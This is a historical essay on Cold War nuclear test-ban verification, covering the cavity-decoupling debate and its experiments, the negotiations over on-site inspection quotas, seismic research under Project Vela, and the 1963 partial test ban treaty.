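Latter and Bethe presented the theory to Technical Working Group 2 in December 1959. Fedorov at first refused to discuss it. He then attacked Latter for having written a book with Teller against a test ban, and asked why he had come: "To help us finish with the testing of weapons or to prevent that?" It was a fair question to ask Latter, but it didn't address the theory, which Bethe was also defending. Bethe later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned, because the big hole theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Soviet diplomats asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to get round it.

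The scientific replies were weaker than the political ones. Konstantin Goubkin, a Soviet seismologist, argued that a large cavity would make essentially no difference to the signal, and his colleague Mikhail Sadovsky argued that it might even strengthen it. Sadovsky's effect is real, but it occurs in small cavities. Terhune, Snell and Rodean (1979), in *Enhanced Coupling and Decoupling of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, calculated that a 1-kiloton bomb in granite produces its strongest signal in a chamber of about 2 m radius and is almost fully muffled in one of about 20 m. The British delegation reported that small TNT charges it had fired in cavities that summer seemed to support Latter.

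Barth writes that the Soviet side dismissed the theory as speculation and an act of faith. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet scientists conceded after several meetings that it was valid on paper but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. That was true in December 1959, apart from the small British trials. The group found no way to counter the technique.

### Cowboy

By mid-March 1960 American scientists had finished Project Cowboy, a series of trials with chemical explosives. They fired charges of 20 to 2,000 pounds (9 to 900 kg) in two spherical cavities, 12 and 30 feet (3.7 and 9.1 m) in diameter, about 800 feet (240 m) down in salt. They compared the signals with those from equal charges packed tightly in the same salt.

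Where the cavity was large enough to keep the salt elastic, the signal was about 120 times weaker than from a packed charge in salt. This confirmed that a large cavity could muffle an explosion. Latter still used the figure of 300 to judge the Geneva network, because it compared a cavity in salt with a packed charge in Nevada tuff, the rock on which the network's estimates were based. He explained the gap between the two figures by supposing that a packed charge sends out a signal two or three times weaker in salt than in tuff. But he reported no shots in tuff to check this, and he had inferred the difference between the rocks from the same gap he used it to explain.

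Cavities muffled explosions even when they were too small to keep the pressure below the elastic limit, which surprised the physicists, who had expected the muffling to fail altogether. By Latter's reckoning, a 1,000-pound charge in the smaller cavity exceeded the limit about fifteenfold, yet its signal was about 30 times weaker than that of a packed charge. The cavity was damaged so little that the team used it again with 2,000 pounds, and the factor fell to about 15. Latter put it at about 35 after adding his allowance for tuff. He concluded that a cheat could fire 20 kilotons in a cavity built for 1 or 2, that cavities of this size already existed, and that the Geneva network would not even detect the shot.

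This claim was much more worrying than the original one, because it removed most of the digging. But Cowboy could not support it, because its cavities were shallow. The overburden pressure there was only 50 atmospheres, and even five times that hardly exceeded what salt can bear. At a depth of 1 km, five times the overburden pressure is about 1,000 atmospheres, and salt under that pressure may flow almost like a liquid. Latter and colleagues raised this problem themselves a few months later. They calculated that the loss of muffling at this pressure could be as small as a factor of 3 or extremely large, depending on how much salt hardens as it deforms. They still expected deep cavities to muffle explosions at least as well as Cowboy's, and called for better measurements of salt.

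### Salmon, Sterling and a Soviet shot

The nuclear experiments that Killian thought essential took much longer than two years. In May 1960 Soviet scientists agreed to a joint research programme in which the Americans might use nuclear explosions, provided that Soviet scientists could first open each device to make sure it was not a new weapon. But they would not accept decoupling tests. Press, who was at the talks, reports that they said their objection was moral rather than scientific, because it was wrong to look for better ways to hide explosions. The two governments never agreed on the safeguards, and Washington postponed the nuclear shots indefinitely. The Soviet suspicion that the shots would serve weapons research had some basis, because the Pentagon also planned to use them to study the effects of weapons.

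American scientists eventually tested the idea alone, in a salt dome in Mississippi, in Project Dribble. In 1964 they set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton bomb packed tightly in the salt. It left a stable cavity with a radius of about 17 m, and in 1966 they fired the 0.38-kiloton Sterling inside it. Sterling's signal was about 72 times (plus or minus 8) weaker than that of a packed charge of the same yield. Calculations made just beforehand had given a factor of about 125, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. A later analysis of the records found that a larger cavity would not have raised the factor above about 70.

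The first measurement with a nuclear bomb came seven years after RAND's paper and three years after the partial ban. The measured factor was about a quarter of the 300 that Latter had defended in Geneva. The Soviet refusal of joint trials had helped to leave his figure unchallenged during the negotiations.

The Soviet Union later provided the best evidence on undersized cavities. In 1971 it set off 64 kilotons in a salt dome at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, leaving a cavity about 74 m across at a depth of nearly 1,000 m. By RAND's rule, that cavity was large enough for about 3 kilotons. In 1976 Soviet engineers set off 8 to 10 kilotons in it. The signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker than a packed charge would have produced, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling predicted a factor of 50 to 65. In Cowboy, the reduction had been that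 small only when the charge was about thirty times too large for its cavity. At Azgir the bomb was only about three times too large, so a cheat could not rely on Latter's small cavities at the depth where he would need them.

### Digging the hole in secret

Both nuclear experiments used cavities made by earlier nuclear explosions, a method of little use to a secret tester. Making a cavity big enough to muffle a given bomb fully takes an explosion 14 to 20 times larger, which stations around the world would record. A secret tester would therefore have to dig the cavity. According to the National Research Council, no country is known to have fired a decoupled nuclear shot in a salt cavity that it had dug. In 1985 the United States fired a small bomb, Mill Yard, in a chamber mined from soft rock in Nevada. But the chamber had only about a hundredth of the volume needed to muffle 1 kiloton fully,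 and how far it weakened the signal is uncertain.

Early cost estimates suggested that digging the cavity would not be very hard. The Berkner panel allowed a pressure of only 50 atmospheres, which required a hole about twice as large as RAND's, and estimated that a cavity for 7 kilotons would take six months to a year and cost $4 million to $7 million. In 1960, Press estimated about two years and $5 million to $20 million for a 5-kiloton cavity, and thought that so many men and machines could be difficult to hide from intelligence agents. He still judged that a nation determined to do it "probably could succeed".

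The cost would hardly have stopped a government that was building hydrogen bombs. Removing the salt or rock would have been a bigger difficulty. In salt, engineers can pump in fresh water and bring the salt up as brine, but each cubic metre of salt takes about seven of water. A 350,000-cubic-metre cavity, for a 5-kiloton explosion, would take nearly 2.5 million cubic metres of water, or some 3,400 a day for two years. The engineers would need a source for that water and somewhere to put the brine. In hard rock, miners would have to haul the spoil to the surface and hide it there.

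The cavity then has to be emptied, because a bomb in a brine-filled cavity is not decoupled at all. Operators of commercial salt cavities rarely do this, since the walls may collapse without pressure from inside. If the cavity is too shallow, radioactive gas may escape, and if it is too deep, the salt slowly flows shut. The maximum depth for an air-filled cavity is somewhere between about 900 and 1,300 m. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers used fifteen nuclear explosions to make storage cavities in salt near Astrakhan, at depths of 900 to 1,100 m, and most or all of them had closed within several years.

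Salt also has a drawback that the bootlegger comparison leaves out. Teller's cheat would hide among thousands of earthquakes, but thick salt deposits mostly lie where earthquakes are very rare, so even a small tremor there attracts attention. Granite is more widespread, but its many joints and cracks would let gas out and spoil the elastic behaviour on which the method depends. Chemical explosions in hard rock have given decoupling factors of only about 20 to 40.

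### Which doubts held up

The Soviet scientists in Geneva were wrong about the physics. A large cavity does muffle an explosion, and by far more than the tenfold reduction that the Berkner panel was willing to promise. Correcting the reduction factor from 300 to 70 would not have made the Geneva network adequate. A five-kiloton explosion in a full-sized cavity would have looked like 17 tons with the first factor and 71 tons with the second, and the network would have had little chance of identifying either. The lower factor makes more difference for very large bombs, but the main obstacle to hiding those was already the size of the cavity needed. The National Research Council reports that experts generally agree the method is impractical above 10 kilotons.

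The Soviet side was right, however, that a theoretical result did not prove that anyone could use the method. A physicist who had chaired a presidential panel on testing in space made the same point in the Forum on Physics & Society, a newsletter of the American Physical Society. He called the theory "undeniably correct" but said that the important question was how to build a cavity more than 100 m wide undetected and keep it standing. He added that such schemes rested on the assumption that the Soviets would do whatever they could do. RAND had strengthened the adversary argument's premise that a rival can cheat undetected, and RAND's readers took for granted that the rival would want to.

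Bethe himself proposed a remedy, a network of unmanned stations only a few hundred kilometres apart, reporting by radio or wire. They would pick up decoupled shots and might show them to be suspicious, partly because a cavity muffles fast vibrations less than slow ones. According to later calculations for a 10-kiloton shot, the reduction falls from a factor of about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at ten vibrations a second. Fast vibrations fade with distance, so the instruments have to be close, which meant putting many of them on Soviet territory. Press thought the proposal sound but saw no chance of it being agreed in the negotiations, because the Soviet government would not accept the stations.

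## Counting suspicious events and bargaining over inspections

Without stations close to every possible test site, some Soviet tremors would always remain unidentified. The only way to find out what had caused one was an on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to the place where instruments had located the suspicious event. American negotiators asked for such inspections throughout the talks. By the spring of 1963 the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept three, and they never agreed on a number.

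### What a visit could establish

To prove that an event was a nuclear explosion and not an earthquake, inspectors would want to find radioactive debris underground. According to Scoville, the experts of 1958 thought that inspection teams might collect samples at suspected sites. Finding the debris would be hard, because the experts had promised to locate an event only to within about five miles, leaving nearly 80 square miles (200 square kilometres) to search, and Rainier's debris lay in a shell only 17 m in radius. Before drilling, a team would have to narrow the search by looking for signs of digging, such as a shaft or freshly moved earth. In June 1959 Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told senior officials that the earth-moving for an underground test was relatively easy to spot. Thomas Gates of the Defense Department was less sure that intelligence could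 catch violations. That December Harold Brown, who had advised the delegation in Geneva, wrote that an inspection had a "very small" chance of success, as Burr and Montford report.

Soviet leaders objected to the inspectors' journey to a site as much as to the inspection itself. Foreigners would choose where to go in a country that kept much of its territory closed to them, and would see whatever lay along the way. Khrushchev complained to the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection worked for governments that wanted to bring in spies. He had some grounds for this, since Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over their territory in May 1960. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable security measure on the journey, provided the inspectors could be sure they had reached the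 right place and could move freely within a limited area. He also admitted that a suspicious event might occur beside a secret defence installation, and thought the two sides could make some arrangement for that.

### A technical trigger or a fixed number

The 1958 experts had not settled who would decide whether to inspect the site of a suspicious event. American negotiators wanted the decision to depend on seismic evidence. If the stations located an event but their data did not show that it was an earthquake, an international official would certify it as unidentified, and inspectors would have the right to visit the site. Soviet negotiators wanted a control commission to decide, and the Soviet Union would in effect have a veto.

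On 15 May 1959 Khrushchev suggested to Eisenhower that the treaty could avoid the veto by fixing the number of visits in advance, so that nobody would have to vote on them. He named no figure but thought it need not be large, because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

American officials already had a similar idea of what inspections were for. In March 1959 Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, told his colleagues that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that this was a new concept. Others answered that it had been part of the government's thinking from the start.

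Inspecting a sample of suspicious events can be enough to deter cheating, but the sample's size has to bear some relation to the number of events, which seemed very large in 1959. In June, officials discussed a quota of 100 inspections a year. McCone objected that it would cover every event above 5 kilotons but only about 5 percent of the smaller ones. In July, George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's new science adviser, told the president that about 1,715 Soviet events a year were equivalent to half a kiloton. Unless the United States inspected all of them, he said, it had a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below 5 kilotons. Both men were relying on earthquake counts that later proved much too high. Eisenhower concluded that it seemed impossible to control underground tests.

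Soviet officials treated the number of inspections as a political question rather than a statistical one. On 15 August 1962 Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister, met the chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, in Dean's hotel room in Geneva. The Americans explained that they did not expect certainty, only some small chance of checking unidentified events by random sampling. According to the State Department's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, Kuznetsov replied that the problem was "entirely political". He even implied that some events would go unidentified every year. Wiesner offered to send scientists to Moscow to discuss sampling with Soviet statisticians, but Kuznetsov declined because their findings could have no bearing on a political decision.

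The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) contains a joint letter from Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, telling Khrushchev that the gap in numbers came from "two different lines of reasoning". A quota has to grow with the number of suspicious events if it is meant as a sample of them, but three inspections serve as well as seven if it is meant as a gesture of good faith.

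### From twenty to seven, and from none to three

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. In May American officials settled on inspecting 20 percent of the unidentified Soviet events above that level, or about 20 events a year. On 26 July the Soviet delegation made its first specific offer, three inspections a year, and gave up its veto over them. According to Jacobson and Stein, in November it refused to allow any inspections until the first group of control posts was complete, which it expected to take four years. The Western powers wanted inspections to begin after two years.

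In the spring of 1961 the Kennedy administration replaced the flat 20 inspections a year with a sliding scale, which Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Soviet scientists had claimed that their country had no more than 60 unidentified events a year, and American scientists thought there were many more. The United States would take one inspection for every five events, which meant 12 if the Soviet scientists were right, rising to a maximum of 20 for 100 events. The scale was sensible because neither side had to accept the other's count. But on 28 November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its acceptance of inspections.

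| Date | American request, per year | Soviet offer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| From November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| March 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| June 1963 | 7, with a private fallback of 5 or 6 | 3 |

### What Dean told Kuznetsov

On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept on-site inspections after all. He thought he was meeting an American offer, because he understood that Dean had told Kuznetsov in New York that two to four inspections a year might be enough. Kennedy answered on 28 December that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. He wrote that this was already a large reduction from the earlier range of 12 to 20, and that he had hoped the Soviet Union would make an equivalent move. On 7 January Khrushchev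 replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he was agreeing to two or three visits only to remove the remaining differences.

Dean and Kuznetsov had met twice that autumn. William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the official American account at Geneva on 11 March 1963, and the State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva* has the text. Foster said that Dean spoke of a small number of inspections on 30 October without giving a figure, and suggested eight to ten on 7 November. After the second meeting, a Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev repeated "eight to ten" to Dean's companion, Alex Akalovsky, to check the figure, and Akalovsky confirmed it.

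Dean's letter, written two weeks before Foster spoke, matches Foster's account on the eight to ten but differs on the smaller number. Dean recalled that Kuznetsov asked him in October whether the United States could accept two or three inspections, and that he answered "emphatically no". On 7 November, by Dean's account, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev demanding a maximum of two or three, and reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. In Foster's account, Kuznetsov read a prepared text that still excluded any inspection on Soviet soil.

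The difference affects how the mistake could have happened. If Dean remembered correctly, his word "small" and Kuznetsov's "two or three" came up in the same conversations, and a Soviet official reporting to Moscow might have conflated them in good faith. If Foster's record is correct, the lower figure is harder to explain. Foster allowed that there might have been a misunderstanding. But if Timerbaev did check the number, the Soviet mission knew by the evening of 7 November that the Americans wanted eight to ten.

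Jacobson and Stein record a second channel, conversations at about this time between Wiesner and Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts in Geneva. By later accounts, Wiesner sketched a bargain in which Moscow would offer a few inspections, Washington would ask for more, and the two leaders would settle on a number in between. Khrushchev might well have taken such a sketch as an offer.

Kuznetsov's two or three inspections had another weakness. He had called them "invitational", and Dean could not tell from the wording whether inspectors would have a right to come. In August Kuznetsov had said that only the Soviet government could decide whether to issue an invitation. Inspections on those terms would not have deterred secret tests, because a government that had just carried one out would not have invited inspectors. In his January letter, Khrushchev spoke of consent to an annual quota, so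 the letter was a bigger concession than the number suggests.

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, Wiesner repeated what Khrushchev had told an American reporter after the partial treaty. Khrushchev said he had not dared to go back to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, to ask it to allow more inspections, because its members would have said that Kennedy was playing him for a fool.

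### The sealed seismographs

The figures three and seven also came up in a separate dispute about unmanned seismographs. In September 1962, Soviet and American scientists met in London at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings between scientists from East and West. They discussed placing automatic seismographs, known as black boxes, on each other's territory, with the recording equipment sealed to prevent tampering by the host. The Soviet government liked the idea because, unlike the control posts of 1958, these stations needed no resident foreign staff.

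Khrushchev thought the proposal was a British idea that the United States had accepted, while Kennedy had heard it was a Soviet idea. Kennedy pointed out that the American scientists who signed the statement had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist.

Khrushchev offered three boxes and named the places. Kennedy objected that all three lay outside the main earthquake zones. Stations in those places would help detect events but do little to identify them, because a station has to be near an earthquake to record its first motion clearly. Kennedy wanted several boxes around the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific coast and several around Tashkent in Central Asia. He suggested that stations in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might replace some of them. Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three boxes.

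In March 1963 a committee of Congress heard a fuller description of the boxes. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary for its members, *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), they would be large underground vaults, which an international commission's staff would open on periodic visits. Estimates of how much they would improve identification ranged from 15 to 60 percent. The Americans asked for seven boxes and the Soviets still offered three. Wiesner thought the boxes would add little and make the system much more complicated to run, and was willing to accept three or drop them altogether.

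### What seven visits would have bought

An inspection quota is less useful when there are more unidentified events to check. Suppose the stations leave 12 Soviet events a year unidentified, one of them is a secret test, and the inspectors choose at random. With seven inspections, the chance that they visit the test site is 7 in 12, or 58 percent. With three, it is 25 percent.

A government that needs several tests takes a bigger risk. If two of the 12 events are tests and the inspectors make three visits, they have a 9 in 12 chance of missing the first test and, if they do, an 8 in 11 chance of missing the second. The chance of missing both is therefore 55 percent, so the inspectors have a 45 percent chance of visiting at least one of the two sites. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

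| Unidentified events a year | Secret tests among them | 3 inspections | 5 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| 12 | 2 | 45% | 68% | 85% |
| 12 | 3 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| 75 | 1 | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| 75 | 3 | 12% | 19% | 26% |

FAS reports that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4. American stations outside the country could definitely identify 20 of them and had some evidence that another 75 were earthquakes. That left about 75 unidentified events a year, which was the official estimate in March 1963, before any help from black boxes. With so many unidentified events, a cheater had little to fear from either inspection quota.

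The Americans, however, did not plan to choose events at random. Officials explained that they had settled on seven inspections because they could discount many of the 75 events, either because of secret intelligence or because the events lay in deep water or very remote places. If such evidence removed 63 of the 75, the odds would be the same as for 12 events. If a report of drilling equipment then removed another six, three inspections would give a 50 percent chance of finding the test, and seven would cover every remaining event. These odds assume that the analysts had not discarded the real test along with the earthquakes, and a careful cheat would try to test in a place where they would discard it.

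The difference between three and seven inspections therefore mattered most when the number of suspicious events was in the middle of the range. With 75 events, neither quota gave inspectors much chance of visiting a secret test, and with three or fewer, both covered every event. With 12 events, seven inspections raised the chance of visiting a test above the fifty percent that some American officials had told Voss would be enough to deter Moscow, while three left it well below. But three inspections for 12 events would still have been a larger share than the one in five that the United States had proposed in 1960. By that rule, three inspections were enough for 15 unidentified events and seven for 35.

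These figures are too generous because inspectors also have to find the debris once they arrive. If they found it on half of their visits to real test sites, 58 percent would fall to 29 percent and 25 percent to about 12 percent. Brown thought the success rate was far lower than half.

The other complication is timing. Events occur one after another, and inspectors cannot wait until December to choose which ones to inspect. Once they have used up the quota, the host can test freely for the rest of the year, so they have to hold visits back. Dean told Kuznetsov that a quota of two or three was for this reason really a quota of one. Always keeping one visit in reserve would reduce a smaller quota proportionately more. Seven would shrink to six and three to two, and the chances in the 12-event case would fall to 50 and 17 percent.

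### A technical gap or a political one?

Neither side had worked out what an inspection would consist of. On 12 February 1963 Wiesner warned Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that the American government had no clear position on many of the essentials (*Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*). It had not decided whether it could inspect any event it liked or only those that met seismic criteria. Nor had it decided how large an area a team could search, how many people the team would have, what nationality they would be, how quickly they could get there, or who would supply aerial photographs. It also had not decided whether the host could close a sensitive site, whether doing so could block an entire inspection, and whether a blocked inspection would count against the quota.

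Some of these points mattered more than four extra visits, because three inspections of sites that the host is not allowed to close are more useful than seven of sites that it can. In their letter of 15 April, Kennedy and Macmillan complained of an impasse over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number of inspections first and thought the other terms would then be easy, while they did not expect to agree on a number until they had settled most of the other terms.

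By June, Wiesner had proposed a way around the dispute over the number of inspections, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. About 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, and 35 percent in Kamchatka. Both areas were remote and held little that the Soviet Union needed to hide, apart from a naval base and a missile range that a treaty could exclude. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and ask for two more that it could use only in the Kuriles. Wiesner said that this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections usable anywhere. The arithmetic supports him, because if 38 percent of unidentified events fell in the Kuriles, inspectors who spread five visits evenly across the events would make 1.9 of them there anyway.

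He then spread the quotas over five years, allowing 15 inspections anywhere, with at most four in any one year, and 10 in the Kuriles, with at most three. The yearly limits addressed a Soviet fear that the Americans would use every inspection at once and then break the treaty. They also allowed up to seven inspections in a single year, although the nationwide average was still three. This would have let Khrushchev tell the Politburo that he had held to three and Kennedy tell the Senate that he had obtained seven.

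A formula of this kind makes sense only if the obstacle was partly how the number would look at home. Wiesner thought that Khrushchev might not want a ban, might be bargaining hard, or might be unable to go above three for internal reasons. He was blunter about the American side in the 1986 American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, saying that the exact number "really didn't matter" and that most of his colleagues never expected to carry out a single inspection. He said the main purpose was to stop opponents at home from claiming that the Russians were testing and that nobody could prove otherwise. He was looking back after 23 years and had always wanted a ban, so he may have made his colleagues sound more relaxed than they were. But his account fits the government's behaviour in 1963, when it insisted publicly on seven inspections while privately considering five or six.

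In March 1963, *Towards a Test Ban*, an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, the *Crimson*, argued that the difference between three and seven inspections could have no "qualitative significance" for either country. It urged the negotiators to compromise and move on to the nature of the inspection team.

Kennedy had less freedom than the editorial supposed, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Thomas Dodd, a senator from his own party, answered Fisher's defence of the American proposal in a public letter, most of which FAS reprinted. Dodd said that five years of concessions had reduced the inspection system to a hollow shell. He also argued that deception had advanced faster than detection, and demanded a "reasonably foolproof" system inside the Soviet Union. Inspecting a random sample of events cannot be foolproof, so he would have had the same objection to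 twenty inspections as to seven. Holding out for seven would not have won Dodd's vote, but settling for five might have lost Kennedy some undecided senators. Wiesner recalled that some of them had threatened to defeat the treaty.

After the partial treaty, Kennedy toured the country expecting to talk about the environment, but found that audiences cared much more about the test ban. According to Wiesner, Kennedy came back feeling he would probably have fought harder for a comprehensive treaty if he had known how much support it had.

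## What seismic research changed, and what it did not

While diplomats negotiated over whether to have three inspections or seven, the American government was spending far more on seismology than it ever had. The Berkner panel, which looked for ways to improve the Geneva network in March 1959, had also proposed spending about $18 million a year on seismology. That was about 25 times the roughly $0.7 million a year that, by Richards and Zavales's estimate, the United States spent on pure seismology before 1960. The panel wanted another $12 million in each of two years for underground chemical and nuclear explosions as monitoring experiments. Congress provided the money for seismology.

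### Project Vela

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran the programme from 1959 under the name Project Vela. With part of the money, the Coast and Geodetic Survey, a federal mapping agency, built the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. It grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, which recorded continuously on photographic paper in the same format. The network solved two of the problems of 1959, the shortage of calibrated stations and the dispute over the make of seismograph. Its earthquake records also helped geologists show that the earth's surface consists of moving plates.

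The government also decided to build seven small arrays in the United States, following the design the 1958 experts had recommended, to detect Soviet tests. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect a 1-kiloton explosion more than 2,000 miles (3,200 km) away, but to identify explosions reliably only when they approached 5 kilotons. Researchers found that a seismometer in a deep borehole picked out signals five to ten times more clearly against the noise, and that filtering the combined output of many instruments also helped considerably.

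On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union conducted its first underground nuclear test, at the Semipalatinsk site in eastern Kazakhstan. Six stations of the new network and one in Sweden picked it up, but most lists of Soviet tests left it out until the 1980s. When a larger test of 40 to 50 kilotons followed on 2 February 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission announced it the same day. That summer TIME reported that American instruments had clearly detected a French test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles (8,000 km) away. Supporters of a ban were delighted. But these were easy cases, because the Kazakh site lay in an area with few earthquakes and both of the 1962 explosions were tens of kilotons.

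The most useful finding for the treaty came from counting earthquakes. In 1959, American analysts extrapolated from earthquake records from 1932 and 1936 to estimate that the Soviet Union had about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above magnitude 4. With newer and better data, they cut these figures to about 40 and 170. The correction accounts for much of what the Hardtack explosions left unexplained in Romney's testimony. The Soviet delegates had been right to challenge the counts. According to Burr and Montford, some Air Force scientists also doubted them, but the work was so highly classified that several years passed before a re-evaluation found the error.

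The correction led the United States to ask for fewer inspections. By August 1962 the Vela data suggested that only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year at magnitude 4.75 or above would remain unidentified, so the 20 inspections proposed in 1960 would have been more than one per unidentified event. American delegates said that month that they would accept fewer, and in November Dean offered eight to ten.

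### Gnome

On 10 December 1961 American scientists set off Gnome, a 3-kiloton bomb, in salt in New Mexico. Project Cowboy had led them to expect that a bomb packed in salt would send out a signal about two and a half times weaker than one in tuff, so Gnome's signals should have matched those of a bomb of little more than 1 kiloton in Nevada. Instead they were larger than those from Logan, a 5-kiloton test in Nevada, and stations in Japan and Sweden recorded them.

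This meant that some explosions were much easier to detect than expected from the Nevada data, which helped monitoring. It also weakened Latter's defence of the factor of 300, which depended on salt giving the weaker signal.

But Gnome also showed how badly seismologists could misplace an explosion. They calculated that the bomb went off about 130 km down, when the true depth was about 350 m, and they also got its position wrong. In 1960 the Soviet Union had proposed letting inspectors visit an event only if the stations had placed it within an area of 200 square kilometres and no deeper than 60 km. Under those rules, Gnome would have counted as an earthquake, and its true site would have fallen outside the area open to search.

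The error arose because waves travel through the earth's crust at different speeds in different regions. A seismologist who assumes the wrong speed calculates the wrong distance from an arrival time. Seismologists can correct for this using events whose positions they already know, but Western scientists had few of those inside the Soviet Union. The joint research programme that the two governments discussed in 1960 might have supplied some.

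Other results were just as mixed. Signals from a single explosion varied considerably with direction. An explosion in alluvium, or loose sediment, produced a signal only a seventh as large as one in tuff and a fourteenth as large as one in granite. This would not have helped a cheat much, because the ground above the explosion would probably collapse and leave a visible hollow.

### A ban that each side could watch from outside

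In the summer of 1962, the new findings led Kennedy to call sixteen officials together to consider whether the United States still needed internationally staffed posts on Soviet soil. TIME reported that Wiesner favoured giving up the posts and relying on distant instruments and inspections. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, was not persuaded: "Scientific findings don't change fundamental principles." He considered international control one of those principles and did not think better seismographs were a reason to give it up.

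On 27 August 1962 the Western delegations presented two draft treaties in Geneva. The first banned all tests and kept on-site inspections. The second banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with no inspectors, no control organisation and no moratorium on underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected the first because of the inspections and the second because it allowed underground tests. James Goodby, an American diplomat who did much of the drafting, recalled in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that he had concluded early that year that a comprehensive ban was probably out of reach.

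Eleven months later it accepted a text almost identical to the partial draft. No discovery in seismology explains the change. Burr and Montford attribute it to the better relations that followed the Cuban crisis and Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963, and to the Soviet quarrel with China. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese government for refusing to sign. Harriman first sought a comprehensive ban. The Americans had brought Frank Press to talk to Soviet seismologists, but their hosts said the seismologists were all away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. After a few days the delegations turned to the partial draft.

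The treaty has five short articles and does not mention verification. Each side would rely on national technical means, its own monitoring from outside the other's territory. This was realistic for most of what the treaty banned, because an explosion in the air sends out sound and radio waves and scatters radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders, and sound from an explosion in the ocean travels very far through water. The treaty also banned any other explosion that spread debris beyond the tester's own territory, so that a party could not cover a surface explosion with a little earth and call it underground. Any party could withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

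American officials applied different standards of verification to different kinds of tests. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, had judged that tests in space and in inland waters would be difficult to detect. The treaty banned both anyway, without inspections, although the American government had insisted on seven inspections a year for underground tests. Cheating in space would have been expensive and awkward, which may explain some of the difference, but the military was also much less interested in testing there than underground.

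### The Joint Chiefs' safeguards

The Senate held three weeks of hearings, where General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented the Chiefs' four conditions as safeguards: continued underground tests, modern laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring. The policy had begun as an attempt to end testing, but Kennedy promised the Chiefs his support for all four conditions. Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that this came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

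Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supported the treaty on the same condition, a vigorous underground testing programme. John Foster, his counterpart at Livermore, urged the Senate to reject it on purely military and technical grounds. Teller told senators that by consenting they would "have given away the future safety of this country". Bethe regretted that the treaty did not ban underground tests but welcomed it as a first step. The Senate approved it on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, more than the two-thirds required.

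The safeguards also shaped later seismology. The fourth promised better monitoring, and the first required underground tests, which gave seismologists hundreds of explosions to study. Those explosions provided most of the evidence that a ban on underground tests could have been policed.

### Comparing two kinds of wave

The experts of 1958 had relied heavily on first motion, but it proved unreliable because background noise often hid it. Don Leet of Harvard, who had specialised in quarry blasts, noticed that underground explosions often seemed to produce a P-wave without the slower S-wave. The S-wave shakes rock from side to side and is usually the stronger of the two in an earthquake. Leet called this sign of an explosion the "lonesome P". But many explosions did produce S-waves, and seismologists did not turn the idea into a dependable method until the 1990s.

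The first successful method compares an event's P-wave with its surface waves, which spread along the ground. At a distant station, surface waves oscillate about once every twenty seconds, compared with roughly once a second for a P-wave. Earthquakes produce surface waves much more efficiently than bombs do, so seismologists give each event two magnitudes, one from each type of wave. If an event's surface-wave magnitude is low for its P-wave magnitude, it was probably an explosion.

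James Brune and colleagues at Columbia University published an early comparison of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions in 1963. Among events with short-period waves of the same size, most earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Another Columbia group later studied an American test in the Aleutian Islands. Its surface-wave magnitude was 3.9, while an earthquake with P-waves of the same size would be expected to reach about 6.1, a difference of about 160 times in amplitude. Two members of that group then applied the method to two events in southern Algeria and correctly identified them as nuclear explosions.

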